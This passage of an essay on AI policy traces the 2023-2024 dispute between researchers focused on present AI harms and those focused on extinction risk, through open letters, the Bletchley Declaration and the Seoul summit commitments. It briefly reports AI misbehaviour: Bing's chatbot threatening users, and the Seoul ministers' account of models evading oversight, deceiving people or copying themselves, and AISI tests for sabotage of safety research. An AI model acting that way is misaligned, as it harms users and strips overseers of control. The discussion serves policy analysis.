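2. Warnings of extinction take a large share of them, because the subject is dramatic and the people who raise it are famous.
3. That share comes out of what present harms would otherwise receive.
4. AI companies gain, because a danger in the future does not oblige them to change what they sell today.

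The conclusion is that people who publicize the risk of extinction leave the victims of present harms worse off, and help the companies whether they mean to or not.

Attention is scarce, and the press coverage of both letters suggests that talk of catastrophe attracts it. It is much less clear which subjects lose attention as a result. A reader who comes to AI through a headline about extinction may end up caring about biased hiring software too, in which case both subjects gain attention at the expense of something unrelated. In 2023 each side relied on its impressions, and researchers did not run experiments on the question until 2025 and 2026.

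Bristow and colleagues give the fullest account of what companies gain from talk of existential risk. It makes a product look powerful, which impresses investors and helps with recruiting. It can also lead to heavy paperwork that small competitors cannot afford, and it lets a company appear to welcome regulation while avoiding rules on copyright or surveillance. News organizations profit as well, because stories about doom attract readers. Well-meaning academics can therefore serve corporate interests without intending to. These gains are not evidence for or against the danger itself.

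The argument also needs a premise that its supporters seldom state, that extinction deserves less attention than it gets. Even if attention to extinction directly reduces attention to present harms, people should stop giving it only if this premise is true. Whether it is true depends on the disputed probability of a catastrophe, so someone who considers that probability substantial can accept the other four premises and go on campaigning.

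### The first replies

Jan Brauner and Alan Chan answered the critics in August in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023). They had volunteered to help word the extinction statement and collect signatures, and the most common complaint they heard was that it was a distraction. To the charge that the statement was an industry ploy, they replied that most signers, themselves included, were academics outside industry. This answers the suspicion about motives but not the critics' point about effects, because a company can benefit from a sincere warning.

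Their main reply is that present harms and extinction risk have common causes, so work on one helps with the other. One cause is that nobody knows how to build AI systems that reliably do what people intend. For example, the designers of the program that disadvantaged Black patients wanted it to allocate care by need, but used past spending to measure it. Because of institutional racism, less money had been spent on Black patients, so the program treated them as healthier than they were. The designers had specified the wrong goal, as the owner of the paperclip factory did, and a more capable system would pursue a wrong goal more effectively.

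The other cause is competition combined with weak accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgment with automated risk profiles for efficiency, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. Brauner and Chan expect the same pressures to make organizations hand more and more decisions to AI, so that it runs much of the economy and the military before anybody knows how to control it.

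Brauner and Chan propose four steps: democratic control over computing power and data, independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, and more money for research on safety and social effects. Audits and human oversight suit both problems, since an official with the time and authority to check the Dutch accusations could have stopped many of them. Monitoring computing power would not have helped those families, because a tax office needs very little of it to produce a risk profile. Brauner and Chan concede that the two kinds of work sometimes differ.

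Legal scholars made a related case in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. They argued that serious AI harms of any kind call for oversight at every stage, from design and training to the adjustments companies make after release, so a regulator built for today's harms would be a first step toward regulating more advanced systems. They also doubted lawmakers would act while the people demanding regulation disagreed about why AI was dangerous.

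### Signatures that fit neither camp

In June, the research community around the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the main meeting of the ethics field, published its own statement. The FAccT statement welcomed the growing calls to protect the public, but said the field had long anticipated such harms, including biased algorithms that deny people lifesaving health care and language models that worsen manipulation and misinformation. It asked policymakers to base policy on existing research and to "fully deploy" the tools already available. It did not criticize either earlier text by name or mention extinction, but its position contrasted clearly with calls for new institutions to meet new dangers. Its demands were vaguer than DAIR's because they did not specify which tools or laws to use.

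More than 250 people signed, including Gebru, Raji, Abeba Birhane and Joy Buolamwini, all well known for their work on the harms of deployed AI. The Future of Life Institute had displayed at least five of the other signers among the prominent signers of the pause letter: Andrew Critch, Vincent Conitzer, Zachary Kenton, Roman Yampolskiy and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later studied the overlap between the two fields with Gyevnár, signed both this statement and the one on extinction, as did Chan. Those who signed more than one of these documents probably thought that both dangers were real and saw no reason to choose between them.

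VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* contrasted the conference's statement with the two earlier ones. But one of those advisors, Alondra Nelson, had posted the opinion of a working group at the Institute for Advanced Study that present harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention". Bristow and colleagues count that group's recommendations among their examples of cooperation across the divide.

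Bristow and colleagues explain why the picture of two camps fits such people poorly. Someone can hold nearly any combination of views on whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether companies hold too much power, and whether developers should publish their models. The political left and right each include people who take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously and people who don't. The journalist Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized—it’s worse than that*, counted at least three extreme positions in the contest to shape the public's view of AI. Bristow and colleagues still see some real differences between the camps. Besides the disagreement about probability, they find a moral one much like Baum's, in which ethics researchers give priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens and safety researchers to the greatest number, including future people.

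The stereotypes also did damage in 2023. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "radical confrontation" for direct attempts to discredit the other side. They accept that sharp criticism can expose hidden assumptions, but warn that hostility puts off newcomers and crowds out mixed or uncertain positions. Bristow and colleagues record the grievances that build up. Ethics researchers say some of them lost jobs or opportunities for raising problems that others then dismissed as pet issues. Safety researchers say their critics answer arguments with words such as "fearmongering". People who remember such exchanges are likely to judge the next letter by who sent it.

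### What the letters taught drafters

The pause letter shows that a joint statement has to do more than name a present harm. The ethics researchers who attacked the letter wanted a demand that applied to products already in use, such as disclosure of training data or liability for what a chatbot produces. The letter did call for liability, and if the drafters had given it the same prominence as the pause, they would have had a better claim to represent concerns about both present harms and catastrophic risks.

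Claims about machine minds appealed to people who already feared loss of control, but put off those who considered them advertising. A drafter can leave out such claims and still describe the danger, for instance by writing that people may become unable to correct or shut down systems they depend on. Dori-Hacohen's objection suggests that some ethics researchers would accept a version that does not rely on human-level intelligence. But many safety researchers worry because they expect AI to surpass people, and a statement that omitted this would lose part of their argument.

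Company signatures on the extinction statement persuaded journalists that fear of extinction was respectable, but they also gave Whittaker and Bender their best evidence that this fear was convenient for the companies. A specific demand that would burden companies tends to keep executives from signing, which may help an organizer who wants the companies' critics to sign. According to Bristow and colleagues, some ethics researchers would like safety advocates to admit that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. This would be an easy concession, but neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement contains it.

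Safety researchers signed the conference's statement on present harms, but the organizers of the other two texts did not list Gebru, Raji, Birhane or Buolamwini among their prominent signers. Safety researchers mostly accept that discrimination by AI is real, while many ethics researchers think that talk of extinction is false or harmful, so a text that doesn't mention extinction offends fewer people. Organizers who want as many signers as possible from both communities therefore have a reason to describe loss of control more vaguely or leave it out. So do governments that want as many countries as possible to sign, as at Bletchley Park that November.

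## November 2023: the Bletchley Declaration

On November 1, 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed a declaration on AI at a summit at Bletchley Park, England. They mentioned bias, privacy and the possibility of catastrophic harm, but nearly every step they promised concerned frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. This imbalance followed from the summit's agenda, which campaigners and computing professionals had been disputing for weeks.

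### The dispute over the agenda

The British officials who planned the summit focused it on two dangers: misuse, such as AI helping someone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control over very advanced systems. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a public introduction to the event, lists both dangers but defines AI safety as preventing harms of any kind from AI, whether to one person or the whole world. In Harding and Kirk-Giannini's terms, the officials accepted the wide meaning of "safety" but organized the summit around the narrow one.

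They did not deny that misinformation, discrimination and mass automation matter, but argued that the Council of Europe, the G7, national governments and others were already working on these problems and that the summit should not duplicate their work. This division of labor makes sense only if the other bodies make progress. In Britain the relevant work was a white paper on AI regulation, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said in a speech on October 26 that the country would not rush to regulate. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*, he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. That is a fair question about the next generation of language models, but researchers had explained years earlier how a hiring program can discriminate.

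Sunak justified the focus on extreme risks by their severity, telling people not to lose sleep over them yet but saying the consequences would be incredibly serious if they came about. He also wanted the summit to agree on the first international statement about the nature of these risks, so the British government planned the declaration from the start as a text about extreme risks.

Critics also objected to the word "frontier". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, who called "frontier" a "moving-target term" that excludes existing models from governance. His complaint fits the definition that four AI companies had adopted in July, which covered only models more advanced than any in existence, so nothing on the market qualified. The British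 government changed the definition to cover models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. This included the best chatbots of 2023 but still left out nearly all the software that employers and welfare offices were using.

BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, asked Sunak to put ethics high on the agenda. *PM should make ethics a priority at AI Safety Summit* (2023) reports the results of an online questionnaire that 1,304 BCS members answered in August. It found that 88 percent thought Britain should take an international lead on ethical standards in AI, and 82 percent wanted organizations to have to publish their ethics policies. These figures are weak evidence about priorities, because a person can agree with both statements and still think the summit should discuss loss of control. BCS had also already taken a side earlier in the year, when it published an open letter,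 with about 1,300 signers, that urged leaders to see AI as a force for good and not an existential threat.

In the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Academy responds to Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Natasha McCarthy, who worked on the academy's policy, welcomed the summit and asked the government to manage AI's existing short-term risks as well as the longer-term ones. After the summit, the academy joined Britain's national academies for science, medicine, and the humanities and social sciences in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The four academies called it crucial to address AI's immediate effects on lives and livelihoods as well as "longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk".

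Scientific bodies of this standing seldom put the two concerns in one sentence. But the academies named no particular present harm, such as discrimination, and asked for no particular law. They also put more emphasis on the near term, writing that longer-term risks are important but that near-term risks "must be addressed" because these can erode trust and slow the adoption of useful technology. A campaigner against biased welfare software would probably have said instead that it hurts people. The academies published their statement after the summit, so it could influence only later ones.

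### The "missed opportunity" letter

The sharpest criticism came two days before the summit, in an open letter to Sunak. Three groups organized it: Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organization; and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions. The TUC published the full text, about a page long.

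The signers called the summit a "closed door event" that was "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by the same corporations that wanted to shape the rules. As examples of harm already happening, they cited workers dismissed by algorithm, loan applicants profiled by postcode, police using discredited software to predict crime, and a few large companies squeezing out artists and small firms. They demanded only that the communities most exposed to these harms take part as equals, and did not ask for any specific law.

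They also argued that dealing with these problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". Legal scholars had made the same case in Lawfare that summer, and people worried about loss of control could accept it. But the letter described existential risks as remote and speculative, which made it hard for them to sign. The organizers repeated the mistake of the pause letter's drafters, who had combined a demand that many people could support with one side's estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

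The number of signers is less certain than the headlines suggested. Connected by Data's announcement, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), refers to "more than 100" organizations, experts and campaigners in one place and more than 100 organizations in another, so the total may include individuals. The signers included Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute, and Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge who had advised the government on data ethics. Computer Weekly reported that the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million workers in 167 countries and territories, also signed. Its leaders' signature shows that organized labor cared about AI at work, but not how those workers would rank the dangers of AI.

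Amnesty International UK separately warned against commitments built on "alarmist narratives" and asked for regulation centered on human rights. Other campaigners wanted a stronger text about extreme risks. ContentEngine's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty*, a reposted press release, lists Yoshua Bengio among those who urged governments to negotiate such a treaty. Sunak's government was thus under pressure both to look beyond the subject it had chosen and to make firmer promises about it.

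### What the governments agreed, paragraph by paragraph

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, has ten paragraphs, counting its two-point agenda as one. In the first, the signers praise AI's opportunities and affirm that it should be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". In the second, they note that people already use AI in housing, employment, health and justice, the settings where ethics researchers had documented most of their cases.

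The third paragraph deals with present harms. The signers accept that AI poses significant risks in daily life, and they welcome the work of other international bodies. They also welcome "the recognition that" a list of things "needs to be addressed", including human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, human oversight, bias mitigation and privacy. This commits nobody, because they welcome only the recognition of a need and do not say who should meet it. They "note" that AI can produce deceptive content and call the resulting risks "unforeseen", although people were already spreading deepfakes. They call all these issues critically important and urgent. The paragraph does not mention discrimination, workers or children by name.

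In the fourth paragraph, on frontier AI, the signers write that substantial risks may come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This is diplomatic language for misalignment, and a reader new to the subject might think it means a chatbot that ignores instructions. Three sentences later they add that the most significant capabilities of these models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They do not explain how an issue of control could become a catastrophe, and do not use the words "existential" or "extinction".

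The signers also affirm the urgency of addressing present harms, but for frontier AI they affirm the urgency of understanding the risks and the possible responses. Read on their own, these sentences give present harms the stronger wording, but the signers go on to make different promises about the two.

The fifth paragraph contains two promises. In the first, the governments resolve to cooperate on "the broad range of risks posed by AI" through existing international bodies, adding that each country should consider a proportionate approach that favors innovation. In the second, they resolve to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier AI, to bring in more countries, and to identify, understand and "as appropriate act" on the risks, including at future summits. The first promise is the only action clause that covers present harms, and it adds nothing to work already under way.

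In the sixth paragraph, the signers say that everyone has a role in AI safety, and they support policies to help developing countries build their own AI capacity. In the seventh, they give developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing and evaluations. They encourage all relevant actors to be open about their plans to prevent misuse and issues of control. They assign no similar responsibility to, for example, a hospital that buys a biased program or the vendor that sells it.

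The governments close by setting an agenda "for addressing frontier AI risk", which is to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop national policies in response. They also resolve to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. In the last paragraph they promise to keep up a global dialogue, continue frontier research and meet again in 2024.

### Counting the words

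A word count shows the imbalance. The Declaration has 1,135 words, counting each hyphenated term as one word and excluding the heading and the list of countries.

| Subject | Where it appears | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms | Third paragraph | 106 | 9% |
| Frontier AI | Fourth and seventh paragraphs, last sentence of the fifth, the agenda and the research network | 515 | 45% |
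| Everything else | Opportunities, general cooperation, developing countries and the closing dialogue | 514 | 45% |

The exact ratio depends on which passages count toward each topic. Counting the opening sentence about AI in daily life toward present harms would raise that total to 133 words. Counting the last paragraph's promise of more frontier research would add 25 words to the frontier AI total. Under any of these choices, the governments wrote four to five times as much about frontier AI as about present harms.

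But only ten of the 515 words describe misalignment itself, in the phrase about control and alignment, and the seventh paragraph adds three more ("issues of control"). The rest of the passages on frontier AI apply equally to misuse, such as a terrorist using a chatbot, and to misalignment. The governments described present harms at greater length than misalignment, then promised steps that would mostly help with misalignment and misuse.

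Participants' discussions the same day were more specific. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) collects summaries by the chairs of eight roundtables. Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired the one on loss of control. According to her summary, the systems of 2023 were fairly easy to control because they needed human prompts, generally failed at planning over time and could do little in the real world. The participants expected future models to improve in all three ways. They judged that existing models posed no existential risk, but that there was not enough evidence to rule it out for future ones. They added that restricting or even pausing some aspects of frontier development might be suitable.

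None of this reached the Declaration. A chair can record a suggestion without committing anyone to it, but 28 governments had to accept every word of the Declaration. The text was diluted, probably because so many governments had to agree on it. The third paragraph on present harms did not cause the dilution, since the passages on present harms are just as vague.

### Disinformation as a link between the two lists

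Disinformation is the only present harm that the governments named as a special concern in the paragraph on frontier AI. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and cases in which frontier systems "may amplify risks such as disinformation". The third paragraph had already noted AI's capacity to produce deceptive content, so the declaration treats the problem as a danger of AI in general that more powerful models may make worse.

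The classification came partly from *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that British officials wrote for the summit. The paper places disinformation and influence operations under misuse, next to cyberattacks and dangerous science. Its section on loss of control considers whether people might gradually hand control to misaligned systems, or whether future systems might actively reduce human control. Disinformation fits easily into such a paper because people spread it deliberately, as with cyberattacks, and more capable models make it cheaper to produce. Bias has no obvious culprit, but the best models also learn prejudice from their training text, so the drafters could have described them as amplifying discrimination too.

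One critic, BCS chief executive Rashik Parmar, told ITPro in *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* that he was pleased by the declaration's focus on present problems, "particularly disinformation". He mentioned personalized fake news at the next election, which he considered more pressing than speculation about existential risk. A signer who worries about extreme risk could cite the same clause as evidence that frontier models are dangerous. The clause does not settle whether governments should police fake news or test future models.

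### The signers, and why they could all agree

The official list of signers is alphabetical. The signers can be roughly grouped into leading AI developers (China and the three countries whose AI companies backed the summit's plan for safety testing) and other countries, divided by income.

| Group | Signers |
|---|---|
| Leading AI developers (4) | China, France, the United Kingdom, the United States |
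| Other rich states (15) | Australia, Canada, Chile, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates |
| Developing and middle-income countries (9) | Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye, Ukraine |

The European Union signed as well, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. Some placements are debatable, since China is a middle-income country and Canada and the United Arab Emirates had developers of their own. The British government told Parliament that the signers represented a majority of the world's population and economy (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

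The governments that signed the declaration had very different policies. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants described their own frameworks, including the European Union's planned AI Act, the United States' voluntary commitments and executive order, and China's rules. Some governments would not have signed a text that required any one of these approaches.

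The Declaration avoids this problem with general words. "Appropriate" occurs nine times, five of them in "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", which lets each government decide whether the clause applies to it. The Declaration refers twice to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". It welcomes codes of conduct without naming one, and fairness without defining it. China and the United States define human rights differently, but both could accept that the protection of human rights "needs to be addressed". India, Kenya and other poorer countries also got a statement that international collaboration should help developing countries build AI capacity.

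The governments at Bletchley used almost exactly the phrase that Stix and Maas had given as their example of a vague agreement, "responsible AI development". They still gained something, because the United States and China signed the same description of catastrophic risk from AI at a time when they cooperated on little else in technology. An incompletely theorized agreement would have required them to agree on a policy measure, and the Declaration contains almost none.

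Far fewer governments backed a more specific text the next day. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the European Union and ten companies or their AI units backed a plan for governments and developers to work together on testing models. The countries agreed to develop state-led evaluation, depending on their circumstances, and the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. China and India did not back the plan. The comparison is imperfect because the leaders met in a separate session, and Britain may not have invited everyone to it. But the drop from 28 countries to ten fits the idea that getting more signers required weaker promises.

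### How the two communities received it

In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who had argued in 2019 that the split between near-term and long-term concerns was a mistake, called the Declaration an important step. He was encouraged that Kenya, the United States and China could agree on these priorities. He was glad that the text covered bias, privacy and human rights, since these problems already affect vulnerable communities, and he warned that a focus on frontier AI must not detract from work on them. He also wanted more on catastrophic risk. His group found that the safety policies companies had published the week before lacked key details, and he asked the next summit to agree on international standards and monitoring.

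Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with the safety community, were also both pleased and impatient. One commenter on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post that reproduced the text, praised the number and importance of the signers and hoped for stronger agreements "with teeth". The list of countries mattered most to this audience, because people who fear an international race need the governments in that race to take part in agreements.

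Campaigners on present harms were less satisfied, including those the government had invited. On the summit's first day, seven organizations and five individuals signed the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). They acknowledged that the possible harms of frontier models might have motivated the summit, but called on governments to regulate "the full range of risks", starting with real enforcement of existing laws. They asked for laws requiring independent testing at every stage of development and deployment, legal liability, and powers for regulators to impose sanctions. They also wanted AI research to be independent of industry, and said companies should not evaluate their own work.

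This communiqué is closer to a joint statement than the "missed opportunity" letter. Its signers included the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and Deborah Raji, all known for work on present harms, as well as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. The communiqué describes institutions built for today's problems as the groundwork for dealing with "potential risks that may arise further down the line", and does not call those risks speculative. It also demands mandatory independent testing, which people with different fears can support for their own reasons. But with only a dozen signers, it is weak evidence that this approach can win broader agreement.

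The communiqué's signers included Marietje Schaake, a technology policy specialist at Stanford who also chaired the roundtable on AI's effects on society. Her summary describes the risks of frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". In this debate, "existential" usually refers to human extinction, but participants at her table used it for the loss of political rights. This made their point more emphatic but somewhat less precise, since Teo's summary uses "existential threat" in a different sense. Like the organizers of the main ethics conference in June, the participants urged governments to make better use of existing tools.

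Amanda Brock, who heads the open technology organization OpenUK, told ITPro that the agreement would need concrete practical detail and that the open-source community should take part. Joseph Thacker, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, doubted that open-source developers would follow the guidelines. His objection points to a gap in the Declaration, which puts the strongest responsibility on frontier developers even though they cannot control every use of a model once anyone can download it. This gap concerns both people focused on present harms and those focused on catastrophic risks.

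### The AI Safety Institute

Britain's most lasting result was a new public body, the AI Safety Institute. Sunak had already announced it on October 26, in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), so the Declaration did not cause it. The government formally launched it at the summit. The Institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce and kept its chair, Ian Hogarth. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* says the Institute would test new frontier models before and after release, and would explore everything from bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme risk of humanity losing control of AI completely.

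The AI Safety Institute's remit was therefore wider than the Declaration's agenda. *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, a briefing by the law firm Bird & Bird, listed three functions for the Institute: evaluating advanced systems, including ways to analyze training data for bias; conducting basic research; and exchanging information with others. By February 2024, techUK (2024), the technology industry's trade association, listed four areas for testing models before release: misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems, and the safeguards that companies build into their products. In its third progress report, almost eight months after it began, the Institute announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead its work on societal impacts.

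So some staff and expertise did go to present harms. But the Institute examined advanced models, and the cases in the "missed opportunity" letter mostly involved simpler software. It also had no power to order changes to a product or to hear an appeal from a worker dismissed by an algorithm. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from the organization behind the extinction statement, stressed that the Institute was not a regulator and would not make government policy.

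The Institute's later work leans toward extreme risks but also covers others. In spring 2026, after the government had renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI), it published an evaluation of the cyberattack skills of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. It also tested whether models would sabotage research on AI safety, which bears directly on misalignment. In the same weeks it published a study of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, and announced a partnership with Microsoft that included research on how well society can withstand AI's effects. These examples from a longer list show public money going to a problem that ordinary users already have as well as to loss of control.

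### The other results, and which concern they served

The participating governments supported a scientific report, led by Yoshua Bengio, on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Its first full edition came out after the second summit. South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual meeting within six months, and France agreed to host the next in-person summit. In its summary as chair, the UK government wrote that participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing. The report, the testing plan and the future meetings all followed from the half of the Declaration that dealt with frontier AI.

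On present harms, the summit mostly endorsed work that others had begun. Britain and other countries welcomed the Council of Europe's negotiations on a treaty about AI, human rights and democracy, and G7 members pointed to their own projects on disinformation and elections. Participants discussed deepfakes, inequality and biased data on both days. They said that addressing frontier risks was "not mutually exclusive" from addressing existing ones, and asked for the same energy and urgency on both. Britain, Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation were among the partners who put £80 million into developing AI in Africa, but the program aimed to spread AI's benefits and did little for people harmed by existing systems.

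Bletchley therefore gives little support to the worry that attention to present harms takes follow-up away from catastrophic risk. The passages on bias and privacy took up less than a tenth of the text and displaced no frontier measure. They may have helped governments to sign, since rejecting fairness and privacy would have been awkward, but this cannot be established without knowing which governments would have refused a text on frontier AI alone. The opposite argument, that catastrophic risk distracts from present harms, has some support because the British government chose to concentrate the summit on frontier risks. But critics cannot show that it would otherwise have spent the time and money on regulating hiring software, given Sunak's reluctance to regulate at all.

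Participants postponed the demanding proposals on both present harms and catastrophic risks. Several wanted to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law. Others suggested treating certain models as dangerous until someone proved them safe, testing models early in training, and requiring an off-switch in critical infrastructure. Participants also raised election interference and protecting people everywhere from AI's harms. The UK government recorded that participants would return to these subjects in South Korea and France. The ten countries and the European Union that had backed the testing plan met again in Seoul in May 2024 and endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

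## 2024: Seoul, and the scientists who put both kinds of risk in one text

The Statement of Intent was an annex to the Seoul Declaration, a longer text that the same leaders signed on May 21, 2024. Sixteen AI companies made safety promises that day, and ministers from 27 countries signed another document the next day. *Science* had published a paper on extreme risks the day before the summit, and an organization of student activists was collecting signatures for a platform that covered nearly every harm people fear from AI. These texts came out within about a week of one another but differ widely in how many concerns they cover, so comparing them gives a rough idea of what a broad text gains in signers and loses in precision.

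### What governments signed in Seoul

The European Union and ten countries signed the Declaration: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their leaders called AI safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and wanted international discussions to cover all three. The British hosts had built the Bletchley summit around safety alone. The ministers organized their own text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, under the same three headings, with six paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. All these texts are in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

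The ministers mostly used "inclusivity" to mean access to AI, although the word sounds like the agenda of the AI ethics community. They promised AI education, digital literacy and help for developing countries, and they wanted the benefits to reach "vulnerable groups". These promises would not help a woman whom a hiring program has rejected unfairly, because she needs a way to challenge the decision. The innovation paragraphs, on matters such as computing resources for small firms and universities, would not help her either.

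In Seoul, governments widened the agenda but wrote less about present harms than they had at Bletchley. Neither the leaders nor the ministers mentioned bias, discrimination or disinformation, though governments had named bias, fairness and deceptive content at Bletchley. The ministers listed privacy, accountability and human oversight as principles, asked companies to consider their energy use, and encouraged everyone involved with AI to "assess, prevent, mitigate and remedy adverse impacts". The word "remedy" comes closest to what campaigners had demanded, but the ministers did not require anyone to provide one.

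The Seoul ministers described catastrophic risk more precisely than the Bletchley signers, who had referred to "unintended issues of control". They recognized that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". A model might do this by getting around its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying itself and adapting without permission. The ministers also acknowledged the need to prevent "misalignment". A separate paragraph dealt with models that help terrorists acquire chemical or biological weapons.

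This list is practical for testers, who can check, for example, whether a model is able to copy itself to another computer. "Propensity" is a useful addition because it refers to what a model tends to do. A model that could deceive its testers but never tries is less worrying than one that tries whenever it can.

The ministers made only modest promises about these risks. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, describes this as countries agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, which is a generous reading of a plan to have proposals ready for discussion.

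The Ministerial Statement was more precise than the Bletchley Declaration but lost few signers. Of the 28 countries that had endorsed the declaration, 25 signed the statement, as did Mexico and New Zealand. Brazil, Ireland and China did not. Ireland's absence matters less because the European Union, to which it belongs, signed. China's absence matters most to anyone who fears an international race. The UK government said that Chinese officials, academics and company representatives attended in person and took part in the ministers' discussion, and that it looked forward to working with China further, but it did not explain why China had not signed. Chinese officials may have disliked the wording on thresholds, the two hosts or something unrelated to AI, so the episode is poor evidence that China will accept only vague texts.

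### What the companies promised

The sixteen companies included a Chinese one, Zhipu.ai, and two from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Among the others were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung, the French developer Mistral AI and the Canadian developer Cohere. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the summit in France.

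A company that follows the commitments assesses its models before releasing them and, where appropriate, during training. It sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and explains how it chose them. It also decides in advance which precautions will keep a model below those thresholds. For example, a company might decide that none of its models may guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. If its newest model can do this in tests, the company adds filters and tests again. If neither the filters nor any other precaution works, it has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

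This action clause is much stronger than anything governments had accepted at Bletchley or Seoul. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Yoshua Bengio, who was leading the scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models. He added that regulation would have to accompany the commitments because they are voluntary. Each company also sets its own thresholds, and although it is supposed to take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", nobody can overrule it.

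The companies also never specified which severe risks they meant. They mentioned neither weapons nor loss of control, the dangers the ministers had described best, so a company could keep its promise with a framework that ignores misalignment. The ministers had not promised to stop anything. A law could combine their description of the dangers with the companies' promise to stop, but the governments in Seoul didn't propose one.

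Present harms appear in a separate paragraph on best practices, which the companies "affirm their commitment to implement". They agreed to develop ways for users to tell whether sound or images are AI-generated, which would help against deepfakes, and to prioritize research on the risks that frontier models pose to society. These practices have no thresholds and no provision for stopping. They apply only to frontier models, so the text again does not cover ordinary hiring software.

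Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, nevertheless praised Britain and the industry for turning to "the most pressing concerns", among which he included misinformation, data security and bias. The commitments he was praising do not mention bias, but he seems to have been sincere about including it, since Cohere's own framework is one of the two in which Silva found a trigger for discrimination.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, counts four companies that joined after the first sixteen and twelve companies that had published a framework. In METR's later list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories still had none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had covered AI that runs on its devices. Since two of the six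 without a framework had joined later, ten of the original sixteen had a framework of the promised kind. This is a fair result for a voluntary promise, and it is easy to measure because the companies had promised to publish a framework by a deadline.

### The *Science* paper

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) tried to cover both kinds of risk in a few pages in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They first posted the paper in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, and *Science* published the final version on May 20, 2024. Three of the 25 coauthors, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The others include the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto, and several Chinese specialists in AI governance.

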